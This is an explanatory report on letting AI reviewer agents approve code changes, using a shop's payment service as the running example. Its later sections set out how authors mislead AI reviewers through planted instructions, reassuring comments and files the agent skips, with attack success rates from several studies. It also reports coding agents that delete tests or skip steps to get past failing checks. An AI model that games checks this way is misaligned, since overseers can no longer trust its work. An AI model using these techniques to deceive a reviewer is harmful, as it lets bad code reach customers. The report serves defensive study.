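The shop can combine GitHub's path limits with risk groups like Anthropic's.

| Files changed | Who must approve | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help pages, in their own folder | The agent, once checks pass | A mistake confuses customers, and an engineer can quickly reverse it. |
| Wording and layout of the checkout page | One engineer | A mistake can lose sales without failing any test. |
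| Charge handling, refunds and login | A payments engineer other than the author | Reversing the code does not give customers their money back. |
| Dependency files | One engineer, after a scan | Copilot does not review these files. |
| Build settings, pipeline workflows, tests | An engineer who maintains the pipeline | An edit can weaken the checks on every later change. |
| Reviewer instructions, approval policy, list of code owners | Two people | These files determine how the team approves later changes. |

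The shop would use code owners to enforce most of the rows that require human approval. The files in the last row need an additional rule, because a single required number of approvals for the whole branch doesn't cover that row's requirement.

Under this policy, a person must still approve the engineer's original pull request, which lengthened the wait from two seconds to five, even if Copilot has approved it. The pull request changes charge handling, a test and the dependency file, and each of these needs a person's approval. The policy saves time on other work, such as changes to the help page that tells customers how long a payment takes. Copilot does not read dependency files, so the policy does little for the thirty dependency updates a week in Cornelißen's example, and the shop needs a different tool for those.

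Build settings belong among the files that need a person's approval, because a one-line edit that never mentions money can let billing errors through. Suppose a setting lists the tests that run before each merge, and somebody removes the charge tests because they are slow. Customers notice nothing that day, but the next error in charge handling can reach the main branch with all its checks green, because GitHub can count a skipped check as passed. Griffiths warns that coding agents sometimes get past failing checks by removing tests or skipping steps. She tells reviewers to read workflow files, test settings and build scripts before any application code, and to block a change that weakens the checks unless the author can justify it.

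The files that instruct the reviewer are even easier to put on the approval list by mistake, because they are written in plain language and often have the same file type as a help page. Copilot also reads instruction files written for other companies' AI tools. If the shop let Copilot approve every text document, Copilot could approve changes to its own instructions. The shop can avoid this by naming the help-page folder in the list instead. It should also compare the list with the paths it has hidden from Copilot, an option GitHub added in June, so that Copilot never approves files it cannot read.

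Claude Approvals can sort changes more finely than file paths can, because its plain-language policy could distinguish a spelling correction in the charge-handling file from a change to the amount charged. But a model then chooses the category after reading material that the author supplied, so a misleading description could affect both the category and the verdict. A description can't affect the category when changes are sorted by file path.

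Both methods rely on the shop's estimate of how much harm a bad change would do. That harm is easier to estimate for honest mistakes than for deliberate attacks. For example, an attacker could do real damage by putting a false telephone number for refunds on a help page, and would choose that page because the shop considers it harmless.

### Whether the approvals are right

The main objection is that nobody outside GitHub can tell how often Copilot approves a change it should have stopped. GitHub gave no such figure at launch or in its November update, which lets users report approval assessments they disagree with. The figures that appeared in December cover Copilot's comments and the issues it catches, not its approvals. At the Balanced level, 75% of its comments pointed to real issues, and GitHub estimated that it caught 61% of issues, compared with 57% at Lite and 67% at Max. GitHub's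 benchmark, ReviewBench, also measures the bugs a review catches.

To calculate how often an approval is wrong, the team needs to know how common mistakes are as well as what share of them the reviewer catches. Suppose the shop sends Copilot 100 help-page changes, 10 of which contain a mistake, and Copilot catches six of those and raises no false alarms. It approves 94 changes, of which four, or about 4%, are faulty. Now suppose 30 of 100 changes to payment code contain a mistake, and Copilot catches 18, again with no false alarms. It approves 82 changes, of which 12, or about 15%, are faulty. Copilot catches 60% of mistakes in both cases, but its approvals are much less reliable for the payment code because more of those changes contain mistakes.

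Anthropic has published results from its own use. It says that between June and September, its Claude Code team more than doubled the number of pull requests it merged, while the share it later reversed fell by more than 40%. The Tech Portal points out that nobody has independently checked these figures. Even if they are correct, the total number of reversals may have risen. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reversed 20% more changes than before. The share could also have fallen because agents produced many small, easy changes. And Anthropic describes Claude's review as one layer of a broader process, so the figures do not isolate the effect of Claude's approvals.

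Supporters reply that human reviewers have no published error rates either. A team trusts a new colleague with more as the colleague's record builds up, and it could widen an agent's list of paths in the same way. Anthropic recommends that most customers start Claude Approvals in observe-only mode, in which it reports what it would have decided without approving anything. A team can run a similar trial with Copilot's advisory assessment by leaving approvals off, saving each assessment, and comparing it with the outcome after the merge.

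The shop would have to assemble this record itself. GitHub's *Copilot-reviewed pull request merge metrics now in the usage metrics API* (2026) describes metrics for the number of merged pull requests that Copilot reviewed and their median time to merge, neither of which measures correctness. An engineer would have to examine a random sample of the changes that Copilot judged ready. Comparing Copilot's judgments with the human approver's is not enough, because the approver may have approved changes without reading them.

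If the engineer examines 30 randomly chosen changes and finds no serious error, the shop can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 10%. With 300 changes and no serious error, the limit falls to about 1%. That rate may be acceptable for help pages but far too high for code that charges cards. The calculation assumes that later changes resemble the sampled ones and that the reviewer stays much the same, but GitHub altered its reviewer repeatedly last autumn. A clean record on colleagues' honest work is even weaker evidence of how the reviewer will handle a hostile pull request.

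## The case for automated checks over approvals

An approval records what a person or an AI system expects a change to do, while a test runs the changed code and records what it did. People who would rely mainly on automated checks think this difference matters more than whether a human or an agent gives the approval. The engineer who approved the longer wait in the payment service predicted that five seconds would stop the double charges without driving customers away. Instead of trusting his prediction, the shop can release the change to a few customers, count the double charges and abandoned checkouts, and withdraw the change if the numbers get worse.

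A persuasive description can't alter those counts. Automated checks also keep working after the merge, when an approval has no further effect. If every reviewer misses a fault, a staged release can still limit how many customers the fault reaches.

### From merge to every customer

In continuous deployment, the pipeline releases each change that passes its checks, with little or no manual work. It can still require approvals. The glossary of *Implementing technology change*, a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, describes automated deployment as the release of any commit that has passed testing and has the necessary approvals.

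For the payment change, the pipeline first runs the service against a simulated card processor that takes four seconds to respond. The old version charges the test customer twice and the new version once, so the change does what the engineer intended. The pipeline then runs policy checks, which are rules that a program can apply to any change, such as a limit on how much it may add to computing costs. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), a report from a research programme at Google Cloud, suggests enforcing such a limit even on changes that a colleague has approved. The shop could also reject any wait longer than ten seconds, or any dependency that is not on an approved list.

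The pipeline then starts a canary release, which sends a small share of customers to the new version while the rest stay on the old one. In the FCA's example, the new version starts with 10% of traffic and gets more as confidence in it grows. Suppose the shop has 20,000 checkouts a day, so 2,000 go to the new version. Customers normally abandon 5% of checkouts, which would be 100 of the 2,000. If the longer wait raises that to 8%, they abandon 160. The shop can compare this rate with the old version's rate on the same day, so a busy Saturday does not distort the result.

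An automatic rollback follows a rule the team sets in advance. The shop might return all traffic to the old version if the share of abandoned checkouts rises by two percentage points. It would then lose about 60 sales in a one-day trial, instead of the 600 it would have lost by releasing the change to everyone. Nobody would need to know beforehand how long customers are willing to wait.

This method is less useful to a small shop. A shop with 50 checkouts a day would send five to the new version and need 400 days to collect 2,000. A rollback restores only the code, so the shop would still have to refund any double charges.

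### What the 2019 survey found about approval

DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) studies how teams build and run software. Almost 1,000 professionals answered its 2019 survey. DORA's *Survey Questions* lists six statements about approvals. Three describe formal control: the organisation has a formal approval process, a senior manager must approve all significant changes, and an external body must approve changes to production. The other three concern whether respondents understand the process, know its steps and expect to get through it promptly. DORA built two measures from the answers, one for heavyweight approval and one for a clear approval process.

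DORA used four more questions to measure how well respondents' teams delivered software, and sorted the respondents into four groups by their answers. The table shows the typical answers in the best and worst groups.

| Measure | Elite performers | Low performers |
|---|---|---|
| How often the team deploys | On demand, several times a day | Between once a month and once every six months |
| Time from commit to production | Less than a day | One to six months |
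| Time to restore service after an incident | Less than an hour | One week to one month |
| Share of changes that degrade service and need a fix | 0–15% | 46–60% |

DORA found that respondents whose organisations required approval from an external board or a senior manager were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. Those with a clear process were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers. DORA also tested the usual justification for boards, that they prevent failures, and found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower failure rate. It suggested that waiting for approval leads teams to release changes in large batches, which are riskier, and its data was consistent with that explanation. One sentence about DORA's earlier research seems to link heavyweight approval with fewer failures, but the rest of the passage indicates the opposite.

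The figure of 2.6 refers to low performers, which did badly on all four measures, so it does not mean that boards made failures 2.6 times as common. One of the measures, the time from commit to production, includes any days a finished change spends waiting for a board. Part of the association may therefore come from how DORA measured performance.

The finding on failures is also weaker than it sounds, because respondents chose their failure rate from six bands, and the lowest ran from 0% to 15%. An organisation whose board had cut its failure rate from 12% to 4% would have chosen the same band before and after.

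The survey also cannot establish what caused what. DORA questioned people at a single point in time, after recruiting them through mailing lists, social media and their colleagues. An organisation with frequent outages may set up a board because of them, and DORA observes that organisations often respond to release problems by adding approvals. An old system in which a change to one part can break another could also both slow releases and make managers want a board. In DORA's statistical model, the link between approvals and performance was significant at p < 0.05, a looser standard than the p < 0.001 that most of the other links met.

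### Boards that rarely refuse

The FCA analysed change and incident records covering over a million changes that a sample of financial firms put into production in 2019. Such records are less prone to memory errors than failure rates that people recall. The firms' change advisory boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year. Major changes still caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for changes of all kinds.

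The boards may still have been useful despite these figures, because firms send them their riskiest changes and a team may repair or withdraw a weak proposal before the meeting. The figures for emergency changes are harder for defenders of boards to explain. Firms shorten some of the usual approval steps for these changes, yet only 1.5% led to a new incident. However, the FCA notes that an incident was often already open for the fault the emergency change was meant to repair, so some new problems may not have been counted.

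Firms that released smaller changes more often had fewer problems, which fits DORA's explanation. But the failure rate was slightly higher at firms that described more of their work as DevOps, which combines development and operations and often involves frequent automated releases. The FCA thought the sample was too small to be conclusive. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) associates effective change management with automated testing and deployment and with less manual approval, though both companies sold automation tools.

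All of this evidence concerns boards and managers outside the team. It is much less relevant to pull request review by a colleague, which DORA recommends keeping. Its 2019 report proposes that someone else on the team approve every change, either in code review or through pair programming with the author. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* adds that teams should flag high-risk changes for extra scrutiny, because treating all changes alike wastes reviewers' attention. A team that cites DORA to justify dropping its colleagues' approvals, or giving them to an AI reviewer, is going beyond what the survey tested.

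### AI-assisted work in the later reports

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses. It measured AI adoption by how much respondents relied on AI, how much they trusted its output and how often they turned to it for a task. Respondents with higher adoption reported faster delivery but also more instability, meaning more deployments that needed immediate repair and more unplanned deployments after incidents. A year earlier, DORA had linked AI adoption with slower delivery and more instability. The effect sizes are hard to compare because the 2025 report expressed them in standard deviations, as DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, explained to TechTarget.

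DORA found that instability was associated with worse product performance and more burnout, whatever the level of AI adoption. It also tested whether frequent failures matter less because AI helps teams repair them quickly, and found no evidence that they do.

Google Cloud (2025) concluded that more changes lead to instability when teams lack strong automated testing, mature version control and fast feedback. That would support putting effort into automated checks, but Google Cloud presents its explanations as hypotheses. When the survey closed in July 2025, 61% of respondents said they never let AI work in the background without direct oversight. The results mostly describe people who chatted with an AI system or accepted its suggestions, not teams whose agents draft whole pull requests.

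A 2026 DORA report on the financial return from AI-assisted development warns that testing and change approval become bottlenecks when engineers produce code much faster, according to *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026), an @IT article for Japanese developers. Harvey's conference talk *AI is an Amplifier* (2026) also treated code review as a bottleneck that teams need to get past. Automated checks do not remove the problem, since somebody has to write the additional tests and pay for the machines that run them.

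The blogger 7ynk3r (2026) reports in *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* that the change failure rate in DORA's financial model rises from 5% to 6% after a team adopts AI. These rates come from a model rather than a count of real failures. At those rates, a team that went from 100 to 200 changes a month would see its monthly failures rise from five to 12, because both the number of changes and the failure rate would increase.

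### Failures that cause no outage

DORA counts a change as failed only if it degrades the service and needs a fix. The FCA's definition of an incident likewise centres on interruptions and faults. Both definitions suit accidents better than attacks, because an attacker, unlike an engineer who makes a mistake, has a reason to hide the effects.

Suppose a dishonest engineer puts a backdoor into a shop's payment service, hidden code that gives her access to customers' card details. The service still charges customers once, and the checkout is as fast as before. The tests pass because nobody wrote one for this behaviour. Abandoned checkouts don't rise during the canary release, so the rollback rule doesn't apply and the pipeline sends the new version to everyone. The shop would report this change as successful in DORA's survey.

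A canary release is also bad at detecting rare events. If a fault affects one payment in 100,000, a trial with 2,000 payments has about a 2% chance of including an affected payment. An accidental fault that rare does little damage before somebody notices it, but an attacker may design a fault to affect only the few payments worth stealing.

Continuous deployment gives colleagues less time to notice the backdoor before it reaches customers. It also lets the shop release a fix within minutes of finding the backdoor. But an attacker may already have the card details by then, and rolling back the release won't undo the theft.

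Defenders of automated checks can answer that a team should design some of them with an attacker in mind. DORA's guidance on change approval recommends building security controls into the platform and the development tools instead of reviewing them by hand. The shop's network could, for instance, let the payment service connect only to the card processor and the shop's own database. The backdoor then could not send card details directly to an outside server, even if every reviewer had approved it. Such a rule is more useful against sabotage than a canary release, because it restricts what the code can do whether or not customers notice anything.

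Each such rule covers only the harm its author thought of. The network rule would not stop a change that sends refunds to the wrong people through the card processor, because the service must be able to reach the processor. A payments engineer who reads the diff might ask why the refund code has changed, even without having foreseen that fraud. The evidence from DORA and the FCA can't show how often reviewers catch such changes, because it doesn't separate sabotage from accidents and would not include sabotage that stayed hidden.

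### Who controls the checks

A check offers little protection against someone who can edit it. An attacker who can't get harmful code past a test may be able to delete the test, loosen a policy limit or raise the threshold for a rollback. Griffiths's warning about coding agents that remove tests applies here, and the researcher Gene Kim mentions silently deleted tests in the foreword to DORA's 2025 report.

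The measurements used to trigger a rollback can have the same problem. If the payment service counts its own double charges, a change to the service can also change the count. The shop can avoid this by taking the number from the card processor's records, which the shop's engineers cannot edit.

The usual reply is that a team can protect the checks separately from the code they test. The shop could keep its rollback rules and policy limits in another repository that a different group of engineers controls. An attacker with a payments engineer's account could then change the payment code but not the limits on it. Signed provenance could help show that the pipeline built the release from the approved source.

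Tests are harder to separate, because legitimate changes often need new ones. The engineer who lengthened the wait added a test in the same pull request, and sending every such addition to another group would bring back the delays this approach is meant to avoid. The shop could let authors add tests freely but require a second party to approve any edit or deletion of existing payment tests.

That second party is an approver, so the shop still has to decide whether to accept a person, a reviewer agent or both. The shop would need far fewer approvals than if every change required one, but each mistaken approval would matter more.

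## Whether the code under review can mislead the reviewer

A reviewer agent that approves edits to the shop's payment tests has to read the code, comments, commit messages and description that their author wrote. A dishonest author can use any of these to mislead the agent. The agent may obey a planted instruction (prompt injection), believe a false account of what the code does (a framing effect), or approve a pull request without opening the harmful file. Most evaluations cover only one of these failures, and a model that reliably ignores planted instructions may still believe a false description.

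### Why a model cannot firmly separate instructions from material

SQL injection is a related problem in databases that programmers know how to solve. When a customer types a name into a shop's search box, badly written code pastes that text into a database command. A customer who types part of a command instead can make the database run it. To prevent this, programmers send the command and the customer's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

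In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C explains that a language model does not separate instructions from data. The model receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. The shop's review rules and the engineer's description are both part of that sequence. Training can make the model give the rules more weight, but nothing in the mechanism prevents it from acting on an instruction in the description.

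Developers can also put markers around outside text or scan it for suspicious wording. David C accepts that such measures make injection harder but warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that a less privileged user tricks into using its authority for them. A reviewer agent fits the description because it can approve a change and an outside contributor cannot. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises teams to assume that some deceptions will work and to limit the damage they can do.

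The description of a change can sway the agent through framing, without giving it any instruction. For example, an author might write that a change only tidies the code that resends charges, and this could be true. The agent needs such descriptions to judge whether a change does what its author intended, so a developer cannot simply train it to ignore them.

### Files that the agent skips

An agent cannot be deceived about a file it never opens, but its approval still covers the whole pull request. Vendors document which files their review agents skip. *Files excluded from GitHub Copilot code review* lists them for GitHub's agent, while *Path-based review instructions* and *Excluding files, folders, or branches with filters* give the default exclusions for CodeRabbit and Bito.

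| Files | What they affect | Skipped by default |
|---|---|---|
| Lock files, which record the exact version of each dependency | Which outside code the service runs | Copilot and CodeRabbit; Bito skips those in JSON format |
| Some test settings, such as `jest.config.js` | Which tests run | Copilot |
| Files ending in `.yml` | Often the steps of the pipeline itself | Bito |
| Files ending in `.md` | Documentation, and also instructions for AI reviewers | Bito |
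| Code that a program generated | How the live service behaves | CodeRabbit; Copilot skips folders usually reserved for it |
| Saved Python data in the pickle format | Data, though loading such a file can also run code | CodeRabbit |

The vendors have sensible reasons for these choices. A lock file can run to thousands of generated lines, and comments on it would mostly be unhelpful. But some of the skipped files control the other safeguards. If somebody removed the charge tests from the shop's test settings, the edit could be in a file that Copilot does not read. A shop that used Bito with its default filters would get no review of most workflow files.

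Teams can change the filters in CodeRabbit and Bito. CodeRabbit also skips folders by name, including any called "generated" or "dist", so a team should check that those folders contain only generated code. A simpler safeguard, which no description of the change can influence, is a pipeline rule that requires a person's approval if any changed file is on the agent's exclusion list.

### What happens when a model hears that code is safe

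*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an assurance of safety changes a model's verdict on the same code. The study used 250 pairs of files from open-source projects, with a publicly recorded vulnerability in one file of each pair and the developers' fix in the other. Three of the vulnerable files were empty, which left 497 files.

Six models judged every file under five wordings of the question, for a total of 14,910 queries. One wording was neutral. Two suggested that the file was vulnerable, one mildly and the other by firmly stating that it had a particular kind of vulnerability. The last two suggested that the code was safe, one mildly and the other firmly. The table compares the neutral wording with the firm assurance of safety.

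| Model | Vulnerable files flagged: neutral | Vulnerable files flagged: told safe | Patched files flagged: neutral | Patched files flagged: told safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
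| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |

With the firm assurance, Sonnet 4.5 flagged about 54 fewer of the 247 vulnerable files. Opus 4.5 flagged about 17 fewer, a drop that was not statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini flagged nine, down from 240. A mild suggestion of safety lowered detection by less than two percentage points in four of the models, but by 23 points in GPT-4o-mini and 54 in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

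We can't predict from these figures how much a pull request's description would sway Copilot. The researchers put the assurance in the question, and a model may trust whoever asks the question more than it trusts a contributor. They also showed the models whole files, with a median length of 707 lines, whereas a reviewer agent would start from a diff. All six models are older than the ones AI companies now sell.

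### Why a high detection rate can mean little

Under the neutral wording, five of the six models flagged more than 95% of the vulnerable files, but they also flagged most of the patched ones. Sonnet 4.5 flagged 97.4% of the vulnerable files and 95.7% of the patched files. A high detection rate alone doesn't show that a model can tell vulnerable code from patched code, since a program that flagged every file would detect every vulnerability. A reviewer that flagged nearly every file would stop nearly every change at the source gate, and engineers would soon learn to override it.

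Some of those alarms were right, because a patched file can contain a second vulnerability that the fix did not touch. Alexopoulos and colleagues examined 240 flagged patched files and found that 75% of the flags were false alarms. For Opus 4.5, 57.5% of the flags in the sample pointed to a real bug. If the sample is representative, Opus 4.5 raised a false alarm on about 37% of patched files, which is far below the 88% in the table but still high for an approval gate.

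The models also often flagged vulnerable files for the wrong reason. Under the neutral wording, Opus 4.5 named the actual vulnerability in 54.0% of the vulnerable files it flagged, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 42.4%. After the firm assurance of safety, these shares rose to 61.5% and 58.5%. Multiplying them by the detection rates shows that Opus 4.5 identified the actual vulnerability in about 52% of all vulnerable files under the neutral wording and 55% after the assurance. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures are about 41% and 44%.

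The assurance mostly removed flags that these two models had raised for the wrong reason. It seems to have made them less likely to flag any file, without making them worse at recognising the vulnerability. For Sonnet 4.5, the gap in flag rates between vulnerable and patched files widened from 1.7 points to 20.6.

This is only partly reassuring for a gate. A mistaken objection can still stop a harmful change, or bring in an engineer who finds the real problem. If the agent withdraws the objection because the author says the code is safe, the team loses that chance.

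### Cloudflare's test with malicious scripts

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, lets customers run small programs on its network and uses language models to look for abusive ones. In March 2026 it found a script containing thousands of lines of comments in several languages meant to convince AI reviewers that the code was harmless. Its researchers then took 100 scripts they had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, added between one and 1,000 reassuring comments, and had seven unnamed models review them (*Threat report*, 2026).

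The test comprised 18,400 calls to the models. Testing 23 versions of each of 100 scripts takes 2,300 calls per model, so the total would fit eight models better than seven, and Cloudflare does not explain the difference. Cloudflare calls the comments prompt injection, but they contained claims about the code and few instructions, so the test is better evidence about framing than about prompt injection.

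Twenty comments did not lower detection in any of the three most advanced models, and 1,000 comments made all three more suspicious. But 20 comments reduced one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% of the scripts to 67%.

Cloudflare puts more emphasis on the finding that detection across all models was 67.3% without added comments but 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of a file. File size probably explains much of that difference. Twenty comments make up a smaller share of a large file than of a small one, so the under-1% group is likely to contain a disproportionate number of large files. The models did badly on large files even without added comments, detecting 17.6% of malicious scripts over three megabytes, compared with 94.1% of those under 100 kilobytes. Adding twenty comments lowered detection to 12.3% for the large scripts and raised it to 99.0% for the small ones.

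The researchers had to shorten 47 scripts to fit the models' limits, so in some cases a model may never have received the harmful lines. Cloudflare reports that models also missed harmful code in files that did fit, when it was surrounded by a lot of ordinary library code. Few pull requests are that large, but one that copies an outside library into the repository can be. A team could refuse to count an agent's approval on pull requests above a certain size.

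The models flagged 98.9% of the malicious scripts in which comments made up more than half of the file. But the test included no harmless scripts, so it cannot show whether the models recognised the malicious code or would have flagged any file with so many comments.

Cloudflare recommends removing comments before the model reads the code, replacing variable names with neutral ones, and asking about a specific kind of abuse. If a file is too long, the system should keep the working code and cut the rest. Two of the advanced models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal when a script had 1,000 comments or more. A pipeline that blocks a change only on a clear "malicious" verdict would let such a script through, so any answer without a clear verdict should count as no approval.

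### Withholding the author's account

Alexopoulos and colleagues also tested two complete review tools, CodeRabbit and a reviewer built on Claude Code, and found that a determined hostile contributor could get approval for 32 of 33 changes that restored known vulnerabilities. When the researchers removed the contributor's description of each change, the tools rejected 16 of the 32, still approved 13 and gave an unclear verdict on three. When the researchers also removed the commit messages and code comments, the tools rejected 12 of the remaining 16.

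The paper's introduction claims that this defence restored detection in all affected cases, while its detailed results show 28 rejections out of 32. Both are consistent because the tools had also approved the other four changes when the description merely named the changed files. Framing had not caused those four misses, so removing it could not correct them. Three of the misses came from a fault in CodeRabbit's system, which the researchers reported to the company. When they simulated a repair, CodeRabbit rejected all three changes in every repeat review. The fourth miss involved a vulnerability that affected only a configuration the project does not recommend.

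The text that misled the reviewer differed between the tools. Removing the description alone corrected 12 of 17 verdicts from the Claude Code reviewer but only 4 of 15 from CodeRabbit. A commit message or a code comment could be enough to keep misleading CodeRabbit, so a team using it would have to remove those as well as the description.

This defence also removes useful information. Without a description, an agent reviewing the payment change would not know that the longer wait is meant to stop double charges, and might object to it as a mistake. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested the defence only on harmful changes, so they cannot say how many honest ones it would delay. A team could run the review twice, first without the author's description and then with it, and send the change to an engineer if the verdicts differ.

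The researchers suggest removing AI security review from the pipeline for contributors a project does not trust, because it may give maintainers false confidence. They expect human reviewers would have found the misleading pull requests suspicious, but they did not test this.

### What more careful review catches, and what it costs

Hiding what a contributor says about the code does not help when the code itself looks sound but is not. In *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a hostile contributor could get exploitable code approved in 20.8% of 159 cases when the reviewer ran Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and in 15.7% when it ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

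Gong and colleagues tried five other forms of review on the 33 changes that the Sonnet 5 reviewer had wrongly approved. One replaced Sonnet 5 with Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026. The other four kept Sonnet 5 and changed its task.

| Form of review | Harmful changes caught, of 33 | Cost of reviewing all 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard review with Sonnet 5 | 0 | $12 |
| The same instructions with Fable 5.1 | 18 | $96 |
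| Static analysis, in which a program scans the code for known dangerous patterns | 20 | $50 |
| Re-reading the whole diff each time the author revises it | 22 | $53 |
| Root-cause check, which asks whether the change prevents the underlying security problem | 23 | $52 |
| Running a supplied test that exploits the vulnerability | 29 | $73 |

Fable 5.1 cost eight times as much as the standard review and caught fewer of the changes than Sonnet 5 did with more specific instructions. But there were only 33 changes, and totals of 18 to 23 caught are too close to rank the methods with confidence.

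The table probably overstates how well all five alternatives perform. The standard review scores zero because the researchers chose changes that it had approved. They did not run it again on those changes, and a language model can reach a different verdict on a second reading, so some of the improvement may be chance. They also did not try the alternatives on the other 126 cases, where a different form of review might approve something that the standard one had stopped.

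The exploit test is a best case that teams can rarely match, because somebody must already know about the vulnerability to write one. Even with the test supplied, the agent missed four changes. In some cases, the test did not cover every route to the vulnerability or every kind of input. In another, the agent substituted a test for a different flaw, and in another, the necessary software was unavailable. In one case, an agent doing a root-cause check similarly verified the wrong security property and approved code that could still crash.

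Gong and colleagues also checked whether stricter reviewers would reject good work. They ran the original developers' fixes for the same 33 vulnerabilities through all six forms of review. All 198 reviews ended in approval, whereas models in the framing study flagged most patched files. The newer models may be better, or a reviewer may find it easier to approve a pull request than to declare a whole file free of vulnerabilities. The models may also have seen some of these public fixes in training.

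Each form of review covered only 33 fixes, so its true rate of false rejections could still be as high as about 9%. Fixes that close security holes are also easy to approve. New features and rewrites, which make up much of a team's work, might produce more objections.

The shop could easily afford any of these methods. Averaged over 33 changes, the standard review cost about $0.36 per change, the root-cause check $1.58 and Fable 5.1 $2.91, including repeat reviews when the author revised the code. An engineer's time would cost far more. The shop could use the standard review for help pages and add static analysis and a root-cause check for anything near payments. Each of the 33 harmful changes failed at least one of the five stricter reviews, though three failed only the exploit test.

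Teams can also limit what a reviewer tells an author. Gong and colleagues recommend giving full feedback on ordinary problems but withholding the location and explanation once a security-sensitive one appears. When the Sonnet 5 reviewer gave only its verdict, wrong approvals fell from 33 to 19 of the 159 cases. But honest authors need explanations to fix their code. In SWE-Review, another study the paper cites, coding agents repaired 21% of rejected changes when given an explanation and 8% when given only a verdict. A practical compromise would be to send the details to an engineer on the team, who can decide how much to pass on.

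### The dispute over eliminating prompt injection

David C thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, because the weakness comes from how language models work. Two weeks after his post, OpenAI took a similar position on its ChatGPT Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated attacks that OpenAI runs against Atlas to fix weaknesses before criminals use them. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams on the web. Anthropic was similarly cautious about its browser extension. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, a 1% attack success rate was still a meaningful risk.

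Newer results give some reason for optimism. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. The browser result comes from Anthropic's own report on the model. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true success rate of about 2% could still produce no successes.

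These rates depend heavily on the setting. The technology site VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards reduced that last figure to 57.1%. Citing Anthropic's figures, VentureBeat also reports that safeguards lowered the rate for Opus 4.8 as a browser agent from 31.5% to 0.5%. The coding test is closest to code review, but a reviewer agent that can open web pages and issue trackers reads more outside text than one confined to a repository.

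An attacker's chance of success also rises with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. David C therefore advises teams to keep logs that would reveal failed attempts, since an attacker will probably need several. A team that looks only at the pull requests its agent approved would miss those failures.

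Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, thinks prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general but sees rapid progress in specific cases (*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, 2026). The AI companies' results do not contradict the NCSC post, because a low success rate for known attacks does not guarantee protection against new ones. By contrast, separating commands from data protects a database whatever an attacker types. David C concludes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. By that standard, an agent could approve changes to the shop's help pages but not to its charge handling.

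Progress against injection may also do little about the other ways of misleading a reviewer. In the Gray Swan figures that Schneier reproduces, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 5.9% of cases against Sonnet 5 and 20.8% against GPT-5.5. Gong and colleagues found the opposite order when the two models reviewed harmful code. Sonnet 5 wrongly approved 33 of the 159 changes, and GPT-5.5 approved 25. That difference could be chance, and the models ran in different review tools. Still, choosing Sonnet 5 for its resistance to injection would not have reduced wrong approvals in that test.

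## What a second reviewer adds

A team can require a second approval in case one reviewer is wrong or misled. The benefit depends on how good each reviewer is and on whether they miss the same harmful changes. If two reviewers each miss one harmful change in five, the share that both miss could be anywhere from zero to one in five.

### The arithmetic of two approvals

Suppose the shop will not merge a payment change until reviewers A and B have both approved it. A misses a harmful change with probability a, and B with probability b. If their mistakes have nothing to do with each other, both miss the change with probability ab. But reviewers tend to make some errors on the same changes, and these correlated misses weaken the gate. If r is the correlation between A's misses and B's, both miss a harmful change with probability:

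ab + r√(a(1−a)b(1−b))

The square root is the product of the two reviewers' standard deviations. Multiplying it by r gives the covariance, which is how much the overlap raises the chance of a joint miss. At r = 0 there is no increase. If the two miss rates are equal and r = 1, B adds nothing because it catches none of the changes that A misses.

In the table, every honest reviewer misses 20% of harmful changes. The last column shows how often at least one of ten independent attempts gets through.

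| Who has to approve | Success of one attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| One honest reviewer | 20% | 89% |
| Two honest reviewers, r = 0 | 4% | 34% |
| Two honest reviewers, r = 0.5 | 12% | 72% |
| A compromised reviewer and an honest one | 20% | 89% |
| A compromised reviewer alone | 100% | 100% |

If reviewer A is compromised and approves everything, its miss rate is 1. The square root is then zero, and the formula reduces to b, B's miss rate. The record shows two approvals, although only B has really reviewed the change. If the shop requires only one approval and A's counts, B's opinion makes no difference and no protection remains.

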